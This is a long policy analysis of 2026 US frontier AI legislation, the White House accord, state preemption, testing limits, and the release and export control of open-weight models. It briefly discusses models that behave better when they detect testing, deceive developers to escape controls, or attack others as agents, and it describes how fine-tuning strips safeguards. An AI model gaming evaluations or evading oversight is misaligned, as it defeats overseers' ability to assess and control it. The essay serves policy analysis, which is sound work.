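The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, shows how most of a pre-release regime could work. The draft assigns responsibility for most of the steps, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office.

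The developer first writes a safety framework, ideally before it has a model to test. The draft would require companies with revenue above $500 million to publish one and follow it. The framework would set thresholds for catastrophic risk and explain how the company assesses that risk, protects its weights and decides on internal and external deployment. For instance, a company might commit not to deploy a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen unless certain safeguards are in place. The draft sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to order compliance.

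The company's staff then test the model against the thresholds. To find out what it can do, they switch off its safeguards and give it good tools, since a determined attacker might be able to do the same. Next, they switch the safeguards back on and try to get around them. If the model crosses a threshold, the company can add safeguards and test again, release the model only to a few customers, or withhold it.

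Test scores do not settle whether a release is safe, so the developer also needs what engineers call a safety case, a written argument for why the evidence shows that the release is safe. The developer might argue that the model cannot perform a dangerous task, or that it can but the safeguards will stop people from using it that way. The draft does not require a safety case by name, but by the day it deploys the model, the developer would have to publish its risk assessments and the steps it took to reduce the risks.

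Under the draft, each large developer would then have to hire an outside auditor, called an "independent verification organization", and give it the access to company materials it needs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license these private auditors. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, and report to CAISI. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the draft, says that auditors would report at least twice a year. If an auditor found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it.

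The developer would choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent enough or used obsolete methods. However, the draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. This protection would make it easier to find firms willing to do audits, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be thorough.

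Auditors also need a standard for what is good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July to replace the June draft, the standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the auditor puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily, although many people would refuse that gamble. The test also does not account for who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

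Under the June draft, the company then decides whether to release the model, unless a court intervenes. A government can take more control by requiring a licence or by giving itself the power to block a release. If the regulator is too slow or understaffed to act, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, whereas a developer subject only to a blocking power can release the model, and the public bears any harm that results.

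Monitoring continues after release, because users find new abilities and new ways around safeguards. Under the draft, developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI, with the same deadlines as in SB 53. Employees who reported violations would be protected from retaliation. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but approving an open-weight release would be close to irreversible.

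### What the federal bills would do

Three serious federal bills on frontier AI existed by December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One is a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now sponsors without Obernolte, although the two are still talking. The second is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The third is Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

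| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Approval before release | Internal use | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Developer, then a private auditor licensed by CAISI | No, but a court can block a model | The developer's framework must cover it | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding safety standards, but a power to block | Loss of control and stolen weights count as safety incidents (July version) | Stronger laws stay |
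| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government tests come first | Stronger laws stay |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, a licence | The licence concerns release | Stronger laws stay |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors hired by the company | No legal requirement | Internal safety teams and controls | No effect |

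Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, and they have a good case on internal use. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before it reached customers. Such a test could still go wrong, as OpenAI's did, but someone who does not work for the developer would be present.

Under SAFE, CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. Tests before release and rules for deployers couldn't do that, because the danger would come from the development process itself. SAFE would also make developers liable for some of the harm their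 models do to third parties.

Rep. Sara Jacobs has described the bill's power to stop models as emergency authority for "a serious and immediate danger". In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), her office also promises civil penalties and due process for companies. Maloy's support makes SAFE the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

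MONITOR would require a licence for each advanced model before release, but private organisations would do the evaluations. Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He thought Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, the Act's July version sorted developers into three tiers. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year. Companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and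 $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed auditor to assess them continuously. Only about five companies would be in this top tier.

The July bill also covered more incidents than the laws before it. The July attack did not count under SB 53 because nobody was hurt. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the June draft did not require actual harm but left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The July bill included such deception and loss of control. Under that bill, OpenAI would very likely have had to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

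A Senate bill drafted in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A narrower Senate measure would have had the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

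The elections in November improved the bills' chances. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But any of these bills would still need Republican votes to become law, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

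### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

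In early December the task force gave companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so and to form internal safety teams, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will have no common standard for judging those controls during the first month.

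The accord is much faster than any bill. An auditor could be at work in January, before the new Congress has held many hearings. But a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law, and it can leave the accord if the findings are embarrassing. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups criticised voluntary commitments in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted mandatory standards set by government, independent audits before both internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE comes close to meeting these demands, while FRONTIER fails the first because it has no binding standards.

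The accord also understates how much influence the White House already has. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licences in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, American developers already need a kind of permission, but they have no published criteria or right of appeal.

### Development for Washington, use for the states

The most disputed part of the June draft was its preemption clause. For three years after enactment, the clause would have barred states from enforcing laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models. States could still have regulated the use and deployment of AI. The clause would also have preserved general laws, such as those on fraud, and common-law claims for damages.

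This division makes some sense. An Illinois law on how employers use hiring software mainly changes hiring in Illinois, but an Illinois law on how a company trains a model affects customers everywhere, because no developer wants to train a separate model for one state. The strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law must override state laws because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing.

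However, development and deployment are hard to separate. A state law against training on medical records concerns development, and a law on when doctors may rely on a chatbot concerns use. But a state might ban the sale of any model that has not passed a test for hacking skills. The state would call this a rule on deployment, while the developer would reply that it can only pass the test by changing how it trains the model. Courts would have had to settle such disputes during a freeze of only three years.

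Trahan's office listed some of the laws it expected the draft to override, according to Roll Call. They included California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942 on watermarks. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft made no such distinction. All three laws cover both development and deployment. California's SB 53, for example, requires a report when a model is released and an assessment of how its developer uses it internally.

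FPF points out that the June draft, in federalising those laws, would also have exempted every company with less than $50 million in revenue, which SB 53 does not do.

Critics thought the states would lose the powers that matter most for safety, Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They were right about harms like the July attack. Nobody had deployed the models involved, so a state that could regulate only use and deployment would have had nothing to regulate. The states would have kept their powers over harms such as biased hiring, where a federal safety test adds little.

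Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan quickly backed down from their June draft. Their July bill overrode state law only on the catastrophic risks it addressed, and left states in charge of child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft for barring even mild state transparency rules. It endorsed the July version, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

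They treat federal rules as a floor that states can add to. This guards against a weak federal law, but it also leaves developers with the patchwork that Londono warned about. As a compromise, federal law could override a state duty only where it already imposes an equivalent one. California could then require tests that federal law does not, but could not make a company file the same incident report in a second format.

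### Large firms, weak tests and politics

Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that regulation can strengthen the leading companies. A licence would do this more than an audit. If a licence review takes two months, a large developer can sell its previous model in the meantime, but a newcomer may have only the one model and still has to pay its staff and rent its chips. An audit can take place while the newcomer sells its product. Schiff was glad that the biggest AI companies were asking for regulation, but their smaller competitors may be less reassured.

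The tiers in the July version of FRONTIER address the burden of audit costs fairly well. A company would need an annual audit only after spending $1 billion on development, when the audit would be a small part of its budget. Like any spending test, though, the tiers would miss capable models that are cheap to develop.

Weak tests are a more serious problem. The Washington Examiner piece admits that adequate tests don't exist yet, and argues for private auditors because they could compete to invent better ones. But until they do, a regulator would be deciding on poor evidence.

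Even a good test has statistical limits. If a model behaves safely in all n independent trials, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about

3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a model that gets 100,000 dangerous requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model can detect when it is being tested and behaves better during tests, more trials will not help.

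Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One successful break-in to a practice network proves that the model can do it, while a hundred failures may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions. This supports a power to block models that fail tests, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case fits that pattern. It is a weaker basis for licences, since a licence may persuade customers and legislators that a model is safe when it has only passed the tests that somebody thought of. Access to the company's records and staff, as well as the finished model, would partly make up for the limits of testing. SAFE's evaluators inside the company would be better placed to get that access than an auditor who visits twice a year.

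Political control worries people who otherwise want strong rules. An official who can block a release could do so to punish a company whose chatbot offends the president, or could approve a friendlier firm's model with little scrutiny. The June draft itself ordered a study of how government pressures AI companies over content. In November, an AP story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the federal testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The ABC News version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), calls the centre tiny and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

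The bills might not make the new regulator more independent. In the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who writes the rules, receives incident reports and licenses the auditors. Congress could instead give the job to a commission whose members serve fixed terms, and require written reasons, deadlines and quick court review. The June draft would have an attorney general persuade a judge, which would be slower in an emergency but harder for a president to abuse. Politics would still play a part without a law, as the administration's informal approvals show.

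### Late start dates

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If Congress passed the bill in February 2027, the government evaluators would not have to start work until August 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

Part of the delay is hard to avoid. The government has to hire people who can test frontier models, and the companies that build those models pay much better. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale and authorised $100 million a year for it. The new regulator would also have to write standards, and companies would need time to prepare for them.

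But most of the other duties need no new staff. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, because publishing a framework and reporting incidents requires little from the state. Congress could start those duties just as quickly, along with rules on containing models during tests, and keep the longer delay only for licences and government testing. In the meantime, it could also require the auditors hired under the accord to send their reports to CAISI.

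## Restricting the release of model weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction has to apply before release, when people know least about what the model can do. In July 2026, a Chinese model came close enough to the best American models to start a public dispute in the United States over whether to restrict open weights.

### What publication changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people went on to download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). If that model had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have stopped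 distributing it but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. Much of the protection on a closed service comes from separate filters that block harmful requests and answers, and someone who runs their own copy of a model can leave the filters out. Fine-tuning can undo the rest, and Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can defeat any model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

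Some of the resulting harm is already common. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the usual tools for making synthetic sexual images of children, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Fine-tuning is a risk for closed models too, since researchers have used developers' paid fine-tuning services to weaken the safeguards of some of them. But the developer of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version, which users must choose to adopt, and those who want the dangerous version will keep it.

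### Safeguards that survive modification

The most promising research tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way. One team's filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, although the filter also threw out many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

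Casper and colleagues conclude from these mixed results that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It is much less effective for general habits, such as refusing harmful requests, or for narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, since attacking and defending a computer system require much of the same knowledge.

ChinaTechNews reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) that in October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI removed hacking-related material from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The company said that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model that can write and debug complex software will still be of some use to a hacker, so the measure probably reduces the danger without removing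 it.

Other researchers train the finished model to resist later changes. Casper and colleagues expect such methods, at best, to make harmful fine-tuning expensive enough to deter people. This is still useful because it may stop amateurs, though not governments. But it gives developers much less control than they have over a closed model.

A developer that relies on filtering its training data may find out only at the end of a long training run that the filtering has failed, and then has to retrain the model or keep the weights private. A law that requires no assessment until the week of release would therefore come too late to encourage filtering, the best available safeguard. The law would work better if developers knew what the assessment involved while they were choosing their training data.

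### How far open models lag behind

The value of holding back weights depends partly on how soon someone else will publish an equally capable model. Several groups measured this in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the research group Epoch AI lists its estimates under *Open-weight models*.

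| Who measured, in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
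| Epoch AI, May | General | Average of the best models since January | 4 months |

Whether open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability may depend on the model. Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures might suggest that they do, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The lag also depends on the kind of hacking. AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short tasks, but almost seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks.

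The figures also depend on which dates are compared. Raschka's figure for Kimi grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days had passed since its release, and it will shrink when someone publishes a better open model. AISI compared release dates, so its figures do not grow as time passes.

Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This difference would be expected if some developers tune their models to questions they can see in advance.

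All these estimates count from a closed model's public release. Laboratories often have better models they have not released, as Raschka notes, so the best closed model in existence is further ahead than the table suggests.

A past lag also does not predict how long the next big advance will take to spread. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not matched them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models turned about half of the flaws into attacks that could run any program on the target machine, while Kimi K3 did this with none.

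Kimi K3 was still capable enough to be dangerous. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own once somebody had given it initial access, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

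### What a few months are worth

With lags this short, keeping one company's weights private would mostly buy time, and the value of that time depends on the danger.

A few months can matter a lot in hacking, because defenders with early access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have an open model that can exploit them. But a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Software makers will waste much of the extra time unless they get updates to users faster.

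A delay of a few months would help much less against a pathogen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in July that even in the best case, defending against a new pandemic virus takes several years of work. A release rule aimed at biological risks would therefore have to hold back dangerous weights for years, and to do that it would have to bind nearly every capable developer in the world.

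A purely American rule would do little at the moment. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, while Kimi was 93 days behind. If the United States had banned Ergo, the most capable open model would still have been available from China.

The short lag also affects how a regulator should set its standard. Moonshot's policy is relative, since it aims only to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking. Under such a policy, a developer may publish a model with a dangerous ability as soon as some closed model has it. An absolute standard, such as a ban on publishing any model that can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, would not loosen as closed models improved. It would make more sense for harms where defenders cannot catch up quickly.

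### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that in 2025 American officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, and issuing an official warning about their products. Officials had also discussed making American companies liable for breaches if they hosted Chinese models, and had drafted supply-chain rules aimed at those models. Colleagues who opposed heavy regulation had blocked all these measures, but some of those colleagues had since left the government.

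The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land, and eventually more than 230. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

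The signatories admitted that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights." They argued that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting targeted action against unlawful copying.

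Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote, "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build a stronger model than the United States has, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also worried about people using open models to carry out attacks, but he pointed out that barring American businesses from Chinese models would not address this, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

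Amodei wanted tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and tests before release, writing that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing." He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his main counterexample.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology policy site Techdirt, disputed Anthropic's position, adding in the headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." He argued that restrictions would lead the world to build its software on Chinese models, much as the internet came to run on Linux. He described distillation as learning from another model's answers, not theft, and noted that Anthropic itself had paid authors a large settlement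 over pirated books.

Masnick's criticism fits Amodei's proposal on distillation better than his proposal on testing. If low-budget developers depend on learning from expensive models, a crackdown on distillation will make open models worse whether or not the law mentions open weights. A test for dangerous abilities would not affect most open models, and Amodei would exempt weaker ones entirely.

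Even so, the same test could affect open and closed models very differently. Suppose two companies have models with the same dangerous skill. The first can add filters, verify its customers and argue that its closed service is safe. The second cannot rely on those measures after publishing the weights, so its model may fail where the closed one passes. This would be fair if the danger is real, but it would amount to a ban on open weights above some level of ability. The letter's signatories warned against "premature restrictions" but did not explain what should happen to an open model that fails a test.

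Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never published their weights. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and many of the other signatories host such models or build products on them.

The federal government did not act on the most drastic options that summer. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that a new White House framework for testing advanced models explicitly placed no restrictions on open models after their release. Separate talks about access to Chinese models continued.

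### Conditions and tiers for release

A government could allow developers to publish model weights on certain conditions, rather than banning open weights or leaving every release to the developer. One condition could be a test in which evaluators try to modify the model as an attacker would. Testing only the unmodified model would show how it behaves with its safeguards intact, which is a poor guide to what people can do with a downloaded copy.

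Another possible condition is a delay. Moonshot already sells access to its models for a short time before publishing the weights. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and released the weights on 4 November. During the delay, the developer can still watch how people use the model and change its plans.

Twelve days is not long, but evaluators can work quickly. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before the weights were due. CAISI needed about three weeks for its full assessment of GLM-5.2. A compulsory delay of 30 to 60 days would allow a first round of tests without keeping an ordinary model off the market, because the developer could sell access in the meantime. The delay would hurt small developers that lack the computers to run a service, but an exemption for less capable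 models would spare most of them.

Özcan and colleagues would go further and make the degree of openness depend on how well a developer can show that its model is safe. A developer might then publish the weights of a low-risk model, share those of a riskier one only with approved researchers, and offer the most dangerous only as a service. The middle tier is hard to enforce, as Meta found when LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023. Approved researchers could instead work with the model on the developer's computers, though this would rule out some kinds of research.

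Licences are weaker still. A developer can publish weights on terms that forbid certain uses, and a company with assets and a reputation to lose will usually comply. But Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though its terms prohibited military use.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers cannot easily monitor open weights after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release and on telling later users about the risks.

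### Where export controls can still work

Export controls are the most forceful tool the American government has used on a model so far. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners in the United States. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

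The Commerce Department used a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company. Lawfare called this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train one. The requirement's legal basis is disputed, and the Harvard Law Review points out that nobody has settled whether a model's reply to someone abroad is an export.

The order worked immediately because Anthropic still controlled the models. A letter could not have had the same effect on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released soon afterwards. Khawam argues that export controls can still help after developers have published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

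Once a model's weights have been released, they are no longer a good place to apply restrictions. A Just Security article predicts that export controls on open models would be porous and would reduce American influence. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports left out openly published weights because officials judged that the benefits of these weights outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration began to withdraw the whole rule that May.

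Restricting chips is more promising, because factories can make only a limited number and nobody can copy them over the internet. Amodei argues that China cannot train models better than America's without American chips. Chip controls don't affect models people have already downloaded, but they can slow the development of the next generation.

They can also make a very large model harder to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, and a chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, then just holding the model requires

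(3 × 10^12 bytes) / (8 × 10^10 bytes per chip) ≈ 38 chips

At $2 an hour to rent each chip, this comes to about $76 an hour. The price would not deter a serious criminal group, but most groups would have to rent the chips from a company that can identify its customers. This safeguard lasts only until models small enough for a home computer match the performance of today's frontier models, which Epoch AI found in 2025 takes a year or less.

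The government can also act against the developer by putting it on the Entity List, which mainly restricts what others may supply to a company. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get American chips and software, and would frighten some of its customers. One of Axios' sources thought that listing Chinese laboratories would in effect cut off American access to their models, but it would not remove copies of Kimi from anyone's computer. Rules on paid hosting would affect ordinary businesses more.

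On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on exporting technology that generates malware. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. It also does not cover access through websites, apps and APIs. The American order of June, by contrast, restricted access to a hosted service.

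The exemption means China's draft would not recall or restrict existing open models. The promise of simpler licensing suggests that a new open release containing a restricted technology might still need permission. If so, China could control its companies' most dangerous releases before publication, which the United States cannot do with Chinese companies.

### Whether weights are protected speech

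An American law against publishing weights could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

Courts have dealt with similar questions about ordinary software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs that export rules restricted. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

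Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because no person writes them and nobody can read an argument in them. But researchers publish and study them, and a government could use licensing to suppress a model whose political answers it disliked. A court might well give weights some protection and still allow a narrow restriction on a model that can help people make a pathogen.

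The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that licensed films, suggests what such protections could be. The Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go before a judge and prove its case. Similar rules for AI would set a short deadline for testing, after which the developer could release the weights unless the government persuaded a judge that the model posed a specific danger. An agency could not block a release simply by never answering.

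Restrictions on selling chips would not raise the same difficulty, because they do not stop anyone from publishing anything. This is another reason to control chip sales where possible.

### Added risk and the benefits of open weights

Whether to restrict open models should depend on how much more harm people can do with open weights than they already could with closed models and the web, not just on whether people misuse them. For much everyday fraud the difference is small, since scammers already use ChatGPT and open weights mainly help them avoid bans.

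For hacking, the difference is larger. The French safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models can also be far cheaper. One long run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. So an attacker can afford to try many more targets, although DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network.

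The comparison should also account for failures of closed models' safeguards. The June order against Anthropic cited a possible way around the safeguards against hacking in its models. Someone who gets past such safeguards can use a more capable model than any open one, at least until the company notices. Open weights therefore add the most risk where closed models' safeguards work well and a single successful misuse can do enormous damage. Biology fits these conditions better than fraud or most hacking.

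Releasing model weights also has substantial benefits. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, American closed models refused to help the company analyse the attackers' code because of their safeguards. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did the analysis instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions, as The Next Web reported. Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for one.

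Researchers also need open weights, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires direct access to a model's weights. Businesses get a cheaper product that a supplier cannot withdraw or change. At release, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and customers unhappy with Moonshot can run Kimi elsewhere.

Governments outside the United States have a stronger version of the same interest. In June, one letter from Washington cut off customers worldwide from two of the best available models. Lawfare reported that Z.ai then advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that users anywhere could download and run themselves, and that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. These users value the weights in large part because nobody can recall them.

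On this evidence, a general ban on open weights would have large downsides and stop few criminals. A requirement to test the most capable models before publication, combined with a power to withhold weights that could help someone cause mass casualties, is much easier to defend. For weights that could help hackers, a shorter delay may be enough if defenders get access to the model first and use the time to prepare.

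Even this narrow rule would fail if one capable developer ignored it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks some cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would be in danger from them too. Moonshot's decision to limit its model's hacking skills slightly supports this view, although China's government has not yet agreed to a common test with the United States.

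## Duties on companies that host and run models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot control who uses them, but most people need someone else's computers to run the largest models. The companies that own those computers can check who their customers are, keep records and refuse service. A law can require them to do this even when the model's developer is in another country.

An inference provider handles every prompt and answer, but a cloud company that rents out bare machines normally sees neither. A duty that is easy for the inference provider can therefore be intrusive or impossible for the cloud company.

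### How much memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in a computer's memory. The weights take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

People who run models often round the weights from 16 bits to 4, usually with a small loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with a trillion parameters needs

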